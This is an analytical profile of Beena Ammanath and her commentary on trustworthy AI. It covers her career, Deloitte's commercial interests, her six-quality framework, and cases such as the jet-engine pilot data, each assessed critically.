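# Beena Ammanath's articles, talks and podcast interviews on responsible AI

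## Beena Ammanath's career and where she speaks

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and technology executive who heads the Global Deloitte AI Institute. The institute is part of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and publishes research and commentary on how companies use artificial intelligence. She wrote the business book *Trustworthy AI* (2022). Since about 2019 she has told companies, in articles, interviews and talks, that AI ethics covers more than bias, that the ethical issues depend on how AI is used, and that every employee has a part in addressing them. Her audience is mostly managers.

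AI ethics here means the question of which uses and effects of AI are acceptable and who is responsible for them. Trustworthy AI means AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is, for example, fair, reliable, secure and explainable. Ammanath often does not distinguish between the two. In the Modern CTO Podcast's *Beena Ammanath* episode, she told the host, Joel Beasley, that Trustworthy AI is Deloitte's name for thinking about "ethics, regulations, policies". By this she meant every consequence of the technology beyond the value it creates.

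A use case is a specific job that an organisation gives to an AI system, such as forecasting when a factory machine will break down. Bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when conditions change. For example, a forecasting system that learned from machines in a cool factory is robust if its forecasts are still right in a hot one. Much of Ammanath's argument depends on the difference between bias and robustness. A program that monitors machines can fail even though it usually has no groups of people to treat unfairly.

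### From databases to Deloitte

Ammanath studied computer science in India in the early 1990s, when the syllabus covered AI mainly as theory. She told Beasley that her first job was as a developer in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. She calls herself a "data geek" and treats AI as the latest use of data. On Develomentor, a careers podcast, she described working as a database administrator, an analyst and a developer before she led teams of engineers and data scientists. She changed jobs whenever one became comfortable, and often changed industry too.

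The fullest list of those jobs is in Stackforce's *Beena Ammanath*, a partly machine-made career profile whose dates may not all be reliable (it lists *Trustworthy AI* under 2019, three years before the book came out). According to the profile, she worked at the British telecoms company BT from 1997 to 1999, then at a dotcom start-up, then at the online broker E*TRADE as director of business intelligence from 2001 to 2005. From 2005 to 2012 she led data and analytics at First Republic Bank. Merrill Lynch bought First Republic in 2007 and Bank of America then bought Merrill, so the Bank of America entry in her biographies seems to refer to the same job under a new owner. She then spent a year at Thomson Reuters.

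At some point in these years she gave up managing a large team. She told the Develomentor host, Grant Ingersoll, that she had wanted more time for her first child and worked for about five years as an architect, a senior technical role with no staff to manage. Hadoop, a system for processing very large data sets across many computers, was new at the time, and she says she learned tools in those years that she would have missed as a manager.

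Ammanath's job at General Electric matters most for her later commentary. She was vice president for data science there from about 2013 to 2017, and in an interview with the careers site Fairygodboss she described leading a global team that turned data science into products. She had no background in manufacturing when she joined. She later told Kate Kaye of Protocol, a technology news site, that her past work included predicting when jet engines would fail and how much power a wind turbine would generate. She then moved to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where she says she was chief technology officer for AI. Alameda County, California, which honoured her in 2018, listed her as the company's global vice president of AI, data and innovation. She joined Deloitte in 2019, according to Kaye.

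Her reasons for speaking in public changed over time. She told Ingersoll that a few years earlier she "did not speak publicly" or blog as she now did, and that she had started partly to recruit, because good data scientists look up the people they might work for. She was already writing a little at GE, where she told Fairygodboss that she enjoyed writing about women in technology, business and AI. She took up ethics later, and when Kaye asked why she had wanted to join a crowded field, she answered, "I really didn't want to." She said that others had pulled her into the debate about ethics and bias about four years earlier, and that she came to think the public was hearing only one side of the story.

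### The Institute, the books and the boards

On 24 June 2020, Deloitte announced the Deloitte AI Institute, a centre for AI research, "eminence and applied innovation", with Ammanath as executive director (Deloitte, 2020). Consultants use "eminence" to mean the publications and talks that build a firm's standing. The Institute was to link Deloitte with academics, start-ups, investors and research groups, and one stated aim was to help the firm's clients.

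Ammanath explained the work to Beasley with an example. A company wants to predict when a jet engine will fail, so that it can avoid unplanned downtime. It may be able to buy a finished product and train it on its own data. If no such product exists, the company could invest in or partner with a start-up that is working on the problem. Failing that, an academic may be developing a solution. Otherwise the company must build one, with its own staff or an outside vendor. It must then settle questions of regulation, good practice and ethics before the system can grow. Ammanath said the Institute's purpose is to connect all these parties so that a company reaches a working solution as fast as possible.

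The Institute's current output has much the same balance. Deloitte's page for the Institute has the 2026 edition of the survey report *State of AI in the Enterprise*, a collection of more than 135 use cases, and many interviews with executives. Most of the titles are about adoption, savings or growth, though some are about governance and risk.

In August 2026, Deloitte's website had two profiles titled *Beena Ammanath* that listed different roles. In one, she directs the Institute and "leads Trustworthy Tech Ethics at Deloitte". In the other, she leads the Institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and Deloitte's AI Incubator, with no mention of an ethics role. The second profile is probably newer because it includes her second book, but neither has a date or mentions her giving up a role. The name of the ethics role has also varied between interviews, so its absence from one profile is weak evidence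 that she no longer holds it.

*Trustworthy AI* came out on 22 March 2022. Deloitte's announcement on PR Newswire (2022) presented it as a guide for senior executives and board members in all industries. Her second book, *Zero Latency Leadership*, is about how leaders should judge new technologies in general. She also co-wrote an earlier book, *AI Transforming Business*.

Outside Deloitte, she founded Humans for AI, a non-profit that she says began in 2016. It tries to bring more women and people from under-represented minorities into AI work. It also teaches AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to question how it is used, even without the skills to build it.

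Ammanath's board seat most closely related to responsible AI is at the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, a World Economic Forum centre that promotes safer and more trustworthy technology, including AI. Deloitte lists her as a current member, but Stackforce lists the seat as ending in 2025. Deloitte also lists her on the editorial advisory board of *MIT Sloan Management Review* and on the board of AnitaB.org, which supports women in technology. Around 2017 she sat on the boards of two data companies, Predii and Iguazio.

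### Who controls the text

Ammanath's public statements differ in who chose the questions and who decided the wording. Her signed articles and books are the most reliable evidence of what she thinks, since she put her name to the argument as printed. The World Economic Forum's *Beena Ammanath* page, for instance, lists a November 2021 article on the merits and drawbacks of chatbots and other virtual assistants. Deloitte decides what goes into its own publications, so a statement in an unsigned Deloitte report is the firm's position, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to her.

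Readers can easily misread sponsored content, which a company pays a publication to carry, or supplies to it, outside the newsroom's control. Deloitte has such an arrangement with *CIO Journal*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s section for heads of corporate technology. According to an announcement quoted by Going Concern, a news site about the accounting profession, Deloitte sponsors "a regular stream of content" there, and the newspaper's news department has no part in creating it. Deloitte's *Risk & Compliance Journal from The Wall Street Journal* carries a similar notice for a sister section.

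Alongside Deloitte's own reports, the Institute's page lists at least eight items with the prefix "WSJ:", including interviews with executives at Cisco, Salesforce and Toyota Motor Europe. These items look like products of the sponsorship, but the list has no bylines or sponsorship labels to confirm this for each one. A *CIO Journal* piece in Deloitte's stream that quotes Ammanath is best read as Deloitte quoting its own executive, not as evidence that the newspaper's reporters sought her out.

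Deloitte has used other respected publications in the same way. In March 2020, *MIT Technology Review* carried *Trust* (Saif and Bramson-Boudreau, 2020), a talk on trust in AI labelled "Sponsored" and "Presented by Deloitte". Irfan Saif was a Deloitte executive, and Ammanath did not take part.

Ammanath sets out her views in a *Forbes* interview by Mark Minevich, an outside contributor rather than a staff writer. California Polytechnic State University, where she has advised the engineering college, announced a *Forbes* appearance of hers under the heading *Dean's Advisory Council Member Beena Ammanath Featured in Forbes*. During her GE years, *Forbes* had also included her in another writer's article on eight women in analytics.

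Journalists vary in how hard they press Ammanath in interviews. Kaye edited her *Protocol* interview for clarity, but she chose the questions, including some that a press office would not have chosen. By contrast, the questions in David Gewirtz's ZDNET interview, *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce*, invite general statements. One combines three questions, and the replies include survey percentages in parentheses. Gewirtz calls it a conversation, but the replies look written, in which case Deloitte's staff may have helped write them. In Maguire (2024), *Deloitte's Beena Ammanath*, a short video interview for the trade publication *eWeek*, Ammanath presented survey results about workers' attitudes to AI. *eWeek* states that its content is editorially independent, which applies to the decision to run the interview but does not verify the figures.

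In podcast interviews, the host controls the questions, and Ammanath has room to explain her reasoning at length, but the interviews are a poor source of objections to it. Beasley, for example, began by telling her that he had sent his team to find "some of the brightest people in the world on AI". Kimberly Nevala, who hosted Pondering AI's *An Outlook on AI Ethics with Beena Ammanath*, is a strategic adviser at SAS, which sells analytics software.

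Ammanath also hosts *AI Ignition*, Deloitte's monthly series. In the episode *Applying AI ethically*, she interviewed Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of AI at the World Economic Forum, who advised companies to make buying AI "a thoughtful choice" and to learn about the ethical issues first. Ammanath may well agree with this advice, but interviewing Firth-Butterfield doesn't mean she endorses it.

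### What Deloitte sells

All this matters more than it would if Ammanath worked for a university, because Deloitte sells advice on the subject she speaks about. When Deloitte announced the Institute in 2020, it promised both to "raise awareness" of AI ethics and to "provide services". A speaker's biography at Analytics India Magazine describes her as leading "Deloitte's AI Ethics market offering". In a joint brochure with IBM, Deloitte reports that 48% of surveyed executives named insufficient trust as the top obstacle to wider use of AI, and offers to help companies put AI governance into practice.

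Her best-known argument also appears in Deloitte's marketing. In *Trustworthy AI*, she complained of headlines that "fret over AI bias" while ignoring the rest of the subject. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice*, a page promoting the firm's approach, makes the same complaint in similar terms, that people reduce the matter to bias when it is only one of several dimensions that need governance. The argument may be sound, but it also gives the firm more services to sell, and the firm's repetition of it is not independent support.

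Deloitte's commercial interest probably favors cautious adoption of AI, because a consultancy gains when companies adopt AI and worry enough to pay for guidance, and gains little when they decide not to use it. Ammanath's usual position, that AI is worth having if one takes care, suits that business well. She told Beasley that she is "definitely an AI optimist", but her career in industrial data would explain that optimism even without Deloitte's commercial interest. Her public remarks are not enough to separate the two influences.

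Deloitte had won a $106 million contract in 2020 to build the Pentagon's AI development platform, and Kaye asked Ammanath whether anyone on such projects asks what could go wrong. "I don't do client work," Ammanath replied. She said her job was to change how Deloitte works internally, and that teams serving clients come to her for questions to raise. She thought she had a request in her mailbox about another government client. When Kaye asked whether any of this reached the customer, Ammanath said she knew the conversation was happening, and that teams could tell a client about the guardrails (rules, checks and technical limits) they would put in place. She did not name a project that had changed as a result.

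## What her signed articles argue

In her articles, Ammanath assumes that managers are right to use AI and tells them what to check. In 2020 she and Irfan Saif wrote *"Trustworthy AI" is a framework to help manage unique risk* for *MIT Technology Review*. The article presents Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework, a list of qualities to check in an AI system.

### The six qualities

Ammanath (2019) had already given the same list in *Trust at the center*, a short article for the trade site AI Business. Her reasons there are mostly commercial. A company that uses AI unethically, even by accident, can lose revenue, pay fines and damage its reputation. Customers give up their data in exchange for apparently free services, and they trust companies to use it fairly. She therefore told boards and senior executives to act without waiting for lawmakers. The argument is weaker for harms that customers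 and regulators are unlikely to discover, because those cost the company little.

The table lists what she asked companies to check in 2019. It also includes points from Open Sistemas' *Let's talk about the Trustworthy AI framework*, which appears to be a retranslated copy of the 2020 article, so its wording may not be hers.

| Quality | What to check (2019) | Further points (apparent copy of the 2020 article) |
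|---|---|---|
| Fair and impartial | Internal and external checks keep discriminatory bias in data and code to a minimum | The company has decided what "fair" means for this system |
| Transparent and explainable | People can inspect the algorithms and understand how the system uses their data and reaches decisions | The company knows which use cases most need explanations |
| Responsible and accountable | A policy names who is responsible when an output is wrong | Auditors can examine the system, and the company knows how it would report a problem |
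| Safe and secure | The system has protection against attacks that could cause physical or digital harm | Some stolen data, such as fingerprints, is permanent, so the damage is too |
| Robust and reliable | Results stay reliable as new data arrives | The system copes with unexpected conditions and, if it fails, fails predictably |
| Respectful of privacy | The company uses data only for its stated purpose, and customers can opt in or out | Customers have a way to raise concerns |

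A company can test security and reliability, but it has to make a decision about fairness before it can test for it. Accountability depends on how the company organises itself. In 2019 Ammanath asked whether the developer, the tester, the product manager or the chief executive should be responsible for a bad output, and she left the question open.

Deloitte formally announced the framework in August 2020 with six qualities, and its later guide, *How can organizations get started?*, also lists six. Another later account lists seven. It may list responsibility and accountability separately, which would add a heading but no new check. The seven may also come from confusion with the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI set out by NIST, the US standards agency. The guide describes both lists.

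### Impact, justice and autonomy

*Human values in the loop* (Guszcza, Lee and colleagues, 2020), published in the magazine *Deloitte Review*, takes a more philosophical approach. Ammanath was the third of four authors. The article draws on medical ethics and on comparisons of existing AI ethics statements, including an ETH Zurich team's comparison of 84 statements, and proposes three principles. Impact means avoiding harm and doing good. Justice means fair treatment and fair outcomes. Autonomy means that people know when to trust an AI system and can override it when appropriate.

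They argue that managers should use these as design principles, because thinking about an ethical problem can lead to a better product. Their best example is a government agency trying to find people wrongly collecting unemployment benefits. Its algorithm was bound to flag many honest claimants, so refusing benefits automatically would have hurt people who needed them. Instead, the data scientists had the system show flagged claimants a message, such as that nine out of ten of their neighbours reported their earnings accurately. In randomised trials, the messages cut improper payments by about half, and honest claimants lost nothing. This worked because the agency could respond mildly, whereas a bank must eventually approve or reject a loan application.

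Another case supports Ammanath's view that AI ethics covers more than bias. A device used ultrasound images to estimate how likely a fetus was to have Down syndrome. When the resolution of the images increased, the device misread artefacts in them as signs of the condition. Thousands of people probably had amniocentesis, a test that puts the fetus at risk, because of these errors. The device wasn't robust, and the harm was serious even though no group had suffered discrimination.

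Different measures of fairness can also conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a widely used tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people. Guszcza and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a high score means the same thing for both groups.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. In each group the tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly. Among people who don't reoffend, the false alarm rate is 10 out of 50 (20%) in group A and 4 out of 80 (5%) in group B. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, someone has to choose between keeping that gap, letting a high score mean different things in the two groups, and missing reoffenders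 at different rates.

The essay is less strict about explanations than the framework. In December 2019, Ammanath wrote that companies should be prepared to open their algorithms to inspection. A month later, she endorsed the view that full explainability is sometimes unrealistic and may not be necessary. Few pilots fully understand the automation in their aircraft, for example, but they learn when to rely on it.

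### Chatbots

In November 2021 Ammanath applied similar ideas to chatbots in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Chatbots and other virtual assistants are here to stay*. Her main example of their benefits is Rwanda, which had one doctor and six healthcare workers for every 10,000 people. Patients there could consult a doctor or nurse by phone and receive a prescription code by text message. She expected chatbots to begin sorting patients by urgency.

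She worries about errors, privacy and deception. Chatbots often misunderstand people with heavy accents, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis or delay treatment. Patients may also not know whether their medical advice comes from a doctor or a machine. She cites a Stanford University proposal to require bots to identify themselves on demand and disclose their history of ownership and use. She also supports Chatbots RESET, a World Economic Forum framework for chatbots in healthcare, and suggests that other industries could adapt it.

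The article is weakest on jobs. Ammanath says early on that a manufacturer with a chatbot doesn't have to employ an extra person to answer routine questions. She ends by predicting that the workers who used to answer them will move to more skilled and better-paid work. She doesn't explain why a company that wanted to save on wages would move them to better-paid jobs.

### Three steps before a launch

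The same month, Ammanath (2021) published *Thinking Through the Ethics of New Tech…Before There's a Problem* in *Harvard Business Review*. She writes that new technologies often spread quickly and society deals with the problems only afterwards. Companies can't predict every effect, she says, but they can prepare for any new technology in three steps.

1. Before the launch, the company pauses to brainstorm risks, bad outcomes and unintended consequences.
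2. It settles early who would be accountable if something went wrong. Ammanath makes this concrete by asking who would testify to Congress, appear in court or answer journalists' questions.
3. It appoints a chief technology ethics officer, with the responsibility and authority to "marshal necessary resources".

The officer would work with specialists in fields such as anthropology, sociology, philosophy and law, depending on the technology. Ammanath cites medicine as a precedent, since hospitals and research centres have long employed ethics officers. She gives the example of a medical school that adopts a virtual reality tool to train surgeons and needs to check that it works equally well across race and gender.

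The second step improves on her 2019 article, because a company that follows it must answer the question she had left open. An executive who expects to testify also has good reason to take the brainstorming seriously. The third step is less complete. An officer with authority over resources may still lack the authority to stop a launch, and without it may only be able to record an objection. Medicine is also a favourable comparison, since US federal rules allow a review board to refuse approval for a study, whereas a technology ethics officer would have only the powers the company chose to give.

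### Bias inside the company

Ammanath wrote Deloitte's *AI model bias can damage trust more than you may know* (2021) with her colleagues Don Fancher, Jonathan Holdowsky and Natasha Buckley. They argue that companies pay too little attention to bias in systems that customers never see, such as those for cybersecurity or compliance. Outsiders don't examine these systems, so a fault can last longer. Once staff, regulators or investors learn of it, they may stop trusting the company as well as the system.

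In Deloitte's 2021 survey on AI in business, about three quarters of respondents were confident or very confident that their AI models were fair and impartial. Ammanath and her colleagues take this as a sign that some users may be oblivious to the danger of bias. The survey is weak evidence for that, because nobody tested the respondents' models and the confident majority may have been right. The article's main cases, including a bank whose fraud detector learns to flag older customers as suspicious, are hypothetical.

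The article advises companies to teach all staff about bias, agree on a common language for risk, involve the people a model affects from the start, and combine human judgement with suitable processes and software. Two executives of the software company Chatterbox Labs support this advice in the article. An endnote discloses that Deloitte had partnered with Chatterbox Labs to develop the kind of software the article recommends.

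Ammanath and her colleagues also use "bias" more broadly in this article than she usually does. One example is a security system that locks out legitimate employees because their working hours changed during the pandemic. That is a failure of robustness, but they count it as bias because they define bias as any systematic error. They also say that bias comes from training data, whereas in her chatbot article Ammanath blamed a lack of diversity among the people who build the systems. A company could act on both explanations, but to fix a particular fault it would need to know which one applied.

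### When the qualities conflict

The framework doesn't rank the six qualities or give a company a way to choose between them when they conflict. For example, a bank can test a lending system for racial bias more easily if it records applicants' race, but it may have promised not to collect that data. Federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place, improves privacy but can make the model perform worse.

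Academic research may not help much either. In a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee searched 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's framework. About 14% had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract, and 88% of those had only one. Researchers may discuss trade-offs in the body of a paper, but the count suggests that most focus on one quality at a time.

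Probasco and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. Researchers mostly used the terms as NIST does, but roughly half the "security" papers were about using AI to protect something else. Nearly two thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination, although the study's summary describes an even split. A board and its engineers could therefore agree to deal with bias and mean different things. The broad definition in Deloitte's bias article adds another meaning.

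In *The Journey to Trustworthy AI*, Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain (2024) call a universal framework infeasible because trustworthiness is complex and partly subjective. They still favour working from a list of qualities, as Deloitte does, but they want each organisation to turn the ones it needs into measurements and tests. They also separate qualities that come with the choice of model from those that engineers can add later. For example, a decision tree is easy to interpret because of its structure, while engineers can secure an image recognition system after training it. A company can use this distinction to see which decisions it must make first, though not to decide which quality matters more.

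Many other frameworks have practical gaps. *POLARIS* (2024) draws on a review of 138 frameworks, of which more than 80% included no tool and only 5.7% covered every phase of software development. Deloitte intends its framework for every phase from design to operation, so it covers more than most. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in an academic paper also titled *Trustworthy AI in practice*, noted that little research had examined whether companies use such frameworks.

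VentureBeat's *The road to ethical adoption of AI* reports a more basic objection from the ethicist Mark Ryan, who argues that AI is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. A company could drop the word "trustworthy" and still make every check in the table, so this objection matters less for Ammanath's advice than it may seem.

Ammanath argues that when the qualities conflict, each organisation must weigh them for each use. In *Human values in the loop*, she and her co-authors decline to prescribe how to apply their principles, because organisations have different goals and people disagree about what matters most. In *Harvard Business Review* she wrote that the best methods would not be "one size fits all". Deloitte's unsigned *Trustworthy AI governance in practice* takes the same position.

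This is a good answer to anyone who wants a fixed ranking, because a parole board owes a prisoner an explanation that a film recommendation service doesn't owe its users. But a company still needs a way to weigh the qualities, and her articles provide only part of one. She proposes an officer to lead the process and gives a reason to consult the people affected. She doesn't set a minimum for any quality that a company must meet whatever the benefits, or explain how an outsider could tell whether the company had weighed the qualities carefully or just chosen the balance that suited it.

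Her signed articles come closest to giving a rule in a passage on explanations in *Human values in the loop*. It says that few people may want an explanation when little is at stake, and that accuracy may matter more than an explanation when a lot is at stake. A company that didn't want to explain its system could cite that passage whether the stakes were low or high.

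## Cases and advice in her interviews, 2019 to 2022

In her interviews Ammanath argues from cases, many from her own career, and she often begins by complaining about the press. As in *Trustworthy AI*, she objects to headlines that dwell on bias in a single use of AI. On Pondering AI, in mid-2021, she called them "clickbait" that aims to "drive that fear", and said that any discussion of ethics moves quickly to fairness and bias. But she also called bias a real ethical issue in that interview, and she later told Kaye that in medical diagnosis it is "a terrible, terrible thing".

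She named no headlines, so the complaint is hard to check. It also fits awkwardly with her own advice to judge every use of AI separately, since a news report about one biased system does that. ProPublica's 2016 report on predicting reoffending, for example, covered one tool in one setting. The mistake would be for readers to assume that its findings apply to AI in general.

Most of her interviews about ethics date from 2021 and 2022. Several promoted the book, and the same examples come up repeatedly. The repost of Kaye's Protocol interview on the Irish site Media Street has no date, and the original page seems to have gone offline. Kaye and Ammanath discuss the book, so the interview likely dates from about 2022.

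### One technology, different uses

According to its description, *A Conversation with Beena Ammanath*, an episode of the podcast TechStuff from 7 March 2022, explains "why you can't use a single example to cover all AI applications". Ammanath usually makes this point by comparing two uses of AI. The table lists her main pairs, including those she gave to INDIAai, an Indian government website about AI, shortly before the book came out.

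| Kind of system | Where she says bias is serious | Where she says it matters less | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in hospitals | Diagnosing a patient | Predicting when an MRI or X-ray machine will fail | Protocol, about 2022 |
| Prediction in business | Retail | Predicting when a factory machine will fail | Pondering AI, mid-2021 |
| Facial recognition | Policing and the courts | Unlocking a phone, or improving safety in a factory | INDIAai, March 2022 |
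| Facial recognition | Flagging people as criminals | Finding victims of human trafficking | Protocol, about 2022 |

These pairs support two different claims. Ammanath says that bias hardly arises with machines. Facial recognition software may be biased whatever its use, but she claims that the bias does less harm in some uses than in others.

The phone is a good example of this because it will usually accept a passcode if it doesn't recognise its owner. Factory safety is a worse example. Ammanath didn't explain how facial recognition would protect workers, but if a safety system misses some workers' faces more often than others', those workers are in more danger.

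Her claim about machines is also too broad. She told Kaye that when a system uses no human data, "usually, bias doesn't come into play". Suppose a system learned to predict scanner failures mostly from new machines in well-funded hospitals. It might miss more failures in hospitals with old machines, and patients there would wait longer for scans, even though the system used no patient data.

Ammanath gave a real example of the same problem on Modern CTO on 22 March 2021. Robotic vacuum cleaners had sucked in the hair of people sleeping on the floor, as many people in South Asia do. She used the story to argue for more diverse design teams. It also shows that a machine can harm one group more than others even if it needs no data about people.

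### The pilots in the engine data

Ammanath's most detailed case comes from her work at a jet engine manufacturer, presumably General Electric, though she didn't name it. She described it on Modern CTO and Pondering AI. ML Minutes' *Building Trustworthy AI with Beena Ammanath of Deloitte* (3 March 2021) seems to have an earlier version. The episode's description includes the question of whether listeners would trust an AI system that predicted engine failures if the information it gathered "lost you your job".

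To predict engine failures, her team first searched historical data for what tended to happen before them. The team found it could see in the data how each pilot had been flying. Pilots who applied thrust too hard wore out their engines sooner.

The company wanted to use this in pilots' performance reviews, because those pilots weren't following their training. (By "the company", Ammanath probably meant the airline, since it employs the pilots.) Her team went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and found no guidelines. The team made what she calls a "conscious decision" to leave the pilots' behaviour out of the project until guidelines existed, and went on predicting engine failures. The airline improved its training instead, and made it more like a game to encourage pilots to fly as they should.

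This was a good outcome if it happened as she describes. The airline had a way to reduce wear on its engines, and no pilot got a bad review because of data collected for another purpose. The airline had a mild response available, as did the unemployment benefits agency in *Human values in the loop*.

Her two accounts differ, though, on what the team did with the data. On Pondering AI she said that the team didn't share it, but on Modern CTO she spoke of "using that data to actually provide better pilot training". Perhaps the team passed on its general findings without naming pilots, but she didn't say so. She also didn't say whether anyone told the pilots what the engine data could reveal about them. She doesn't seem to know how well the training worked, since she said only that it "hopefully drove better behavior".

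Ammanath's statement about the FAA also needs qualifying, because since 2001 the agency has had a rule that limits its own use of flight data from voluntary airline safety programmes to punish pilots. She probably meant that the FAA had no guidance on an engine maker's data or on performance reviews.

The case supports her view that AI ethics covers more than bias, because the main issue was the pilots' privacy. But it undermines the test she gave Kaye. The project began as one about machines, but its engine data turned out to be data about people, which could easily have led to bias. For example, pilots who mostly flew from short runways, where take-off needs more thrust, would wear out their engines faster however carefully they flew. They would then get worse reviews than colleagues with easier routes.

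So a company that decides at the start of a project that fairness is irrelevant needs to revisit that decision. Ammanath partly allowed for this on Pondering AI, where she told companies to keep checking whether the ethical implications had changed.

She also recalled that companies in the early 2000s already personalised their marketing by combining customers' details with data they had bought. They can now combine far more kinds of data, and AI may find correlations that nobody expected. To protect privacy, she wants companies to tell customers what they will use the data for and to keep to that purpose. Customers can't be relied on to ask how their data will be used, and she gave her mother and her teenage children as examples of people who wouldn't.

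### A biased system that finds more victims

In the Protocol interview, Ammanath described facial recognition used at traffic lights to look for possible victims of human trafficking. She asked whether we would still want such a system if it was biased but "60% better than just humans". She didn't answer, except to say that the question was "more nuanced" and that no single rule fits every case. The 60% seems to be an illustration, as she gave no source for it.

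To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose human searchers find 10 victims in each of two groups, while the system finds 24 in the first group and 8 in the second. The system's total of 32 is 60% more than the searchers' 20, but it finds two fewer victims in the second group. A city that replaced its searchers with the system would leave that group worse off.

The city could instead keep its searchers and add the system. The searchers should still find the 10 victims in the second group, and the system may find others. Both groups would then do at least as well as before, although the first would gain more, so this arrangement is much easier to defend. Ammanath compared the system with humans "trying to do it by themselves", which could mean either arrangement.

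The figure also leaves out false alarms. The cameras would have to scan every passerby's face, and the police might stop people the system had wrongly flagged. Searching for victims is therefore more like the police use that worries her than the comparison makes it seem.

### Laws, self-regulation and responsibility

Ammanath opposes banning a technology outright. On Modern CTO she said that lawmakers should regulate AI by use or by industry, because a ban on facial recognition would also rule out acceptable uses. She seems to have made the same case often. The description of EqualAI's podcast episode *Beena Ammanath (Deloitte)*, from the first half of 2022, recommends that policymakers and organisations focus on use cases. The Towards Data Science podcast's interview with her on 30 March 2022 has a chapter on regulation "at the level of application domain".

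This approach depends on knowing what an organisation uses a system for. In the engine project, people wanted to use the data for a second purpose almost as soon as they understood it. A city that installed cameras to find trafficking victims could later use them to look for suspects. A ban is a cruder rule, but outsiders can check whether a city has the cameras more easily than they can check how it uses them.

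Ammanath wants companies to regulate themselves until laws arrive. She told INDIAai that "some level of self-regulation" was necessary because no regulations existed, and that "You cannot let AI go rogue everywhere." Her warning is reasonable, but her claim that no regulations existed is an exaggeration, since laws on discrimination and data protection already applied to many AI systems. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI*, the web page for her 6 April 2022 interview on the firm's On Cloud podcast, calls industry self-regulation "critical until formal regulations are developed", though that is the firm's wording and may not be hers.

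Deloitte's partnership with Chatterbox Labs gave the firm a product to sell to companies that wanted to check themselves. McCormick (2021), in *Deloitte Partners With Chatterbox To Create Ethical AI Technology; Beena Ammanath Quoted*, reported that the product, Model Insights for Trustworthy AI, would monitor and validate clients' models. Laws that required such checks would probably help sell it too, so the product is weak evidence that Deloitte prefers self-regulation. The larger problem is that self-regulation depends on who makes the decisions. Another team could have handed over the pilots' data, and by Ammanath's account no guideline would have stopped it.

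She also thinks companies that use AI share responsibility with the companies that make it. When Kaye asked whether technology companies promote charitable AI projects to distract people from controversial ones, Ammanath didn't address the question. She said that many more companies use AI tools than build them, and that the users are "equally responsible" because the risks depend on how the tools are used.

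On Pondering AI, she said that a technology company has little control over its product once other industries adopt it, so it should build in guardrails or add a disclaimer listing the uses it has tested. A customer with a new use in mind would then know that nobody had fully checked it. This advice makes her view of shared responsibility more practical, since a hospital can't do much to judge a diagnostic system without knowing which patients the maker tested it on. If the maker withholds that information, sharing responsibility "equally" seems unfair to the hospital.

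### What she tells companies to do

Ammanath's practical advice changes little between interviews. She says senior executives and the board should first agree on the ethical principles that matter for the company's uses of AI. They can start from the list in Deloitte's framework, though they may not need every item for every use.

The company should then train all its employees in those principles. She told Kaye that companies already give new employees integrity training on their first day and could add AI to it. She said Deloitte was doing this. The training is for everyone because most employees use AI without building it. Her examples include a marketing intern evaluating an AI tool for recruitment and an accountant who notices software behaving oddly.

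These employees need to know what to ask, and "whom to call" if they don't get good answers. Knowing whom to call may matter more, because an intern who spots a problem can't do much about it with nobody to tell. Ammanath said on Pondering AI that companies have to create a space where people can raise concerns. She didn't say how companies should protect an intern whose concern annoys a manager.

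Her last piece of advice is to add a step to project proposals for considering what could go wrong, whom the project might leave behind and where it is vulnerable. Every project she has worked on already had a section on the return on investment. She calls the added step "the bare minimum" and admits that it doesn't come naturally to her, because as an engineer she prefers to think about what technology can do.

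The step takes little effort, and it comes early enough for a company to change its plans. But people may not know how to answer. Ammanath asked Beasley, a former software developer, what ethical issues a project to predict jet engine failures might raise, and he said he didn't know. After she told him about the pilots, he said he would have marked the throttle data as a useful indicator and thought no further about it. One conversation doesn't prove much, but Beasley is the kind of person who would fill in the form.

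Ammanath says the project team is best placed to answer because it knows what it is building. The team also wants its project to go ahead, and it may know little about the people the system will affect. A company would do better to have someone outside the team read the answers.

She recommends further checks after launch, when the law changes, and when the company buys software from a vendor. Emerj (2022) mentions "a measurable process for screening out downsides" in its description of a podcast interview with her from 22 November. The steps she gave Kaye and Nevala don't include a measure. A simple one would be the number of projects a company changed or dropped because of the review.

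Ammanath presents all this as a way to move faster. In IT Visionaries' *What Does an Ethical Approach to A.I. Look Like?*, an undated podcast episode, she divided work on AI into research, applications, and consequences and risks, and said that guardrails would let companies "innovate faster". On Modern CTO, she said this was because fear and a lack of clear rules hold companies back. That is plausible for a company hesitating over whether to use AI at all. But a guardrail may hinder a company that already knows what it wants, as it did when the airline couldn't use the engine data to review its pilots.

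### Surrounding the data scientists

Humans for AI grew out of Ammanath's experience of hiring. She told INDIAai that when she set up her first data science team, her first few hires were mostly men, and she was the only woman. She thinks a team's makeup affects the product. AI partly automates human decisions, so a system that only one kind of person has examined will be "incomplete" as well as biased.

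Her solution doesn't require everyone to learn to code, because an AI team also needs designers, testers, product managers and people who know the field, such as nurses for a healthcare product. Humans for AI prepares its students for these jobs, to "surround" the data scientists. She expects this to improve both the products and the diversity of the teams. She also told Beasley that the next good ideas for AI would come from teachers, lawyers, doctors and nurses, because they know which parts of their work a machine could do.

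The programme has reached some people whom technology companies rarely recruit. Ammanath said its first group on a university campus, before the pandemic, had about 40 members, seven of whom came from a rescue centre for victims of human trafficking. She didn't say how many members went on to work in AI.

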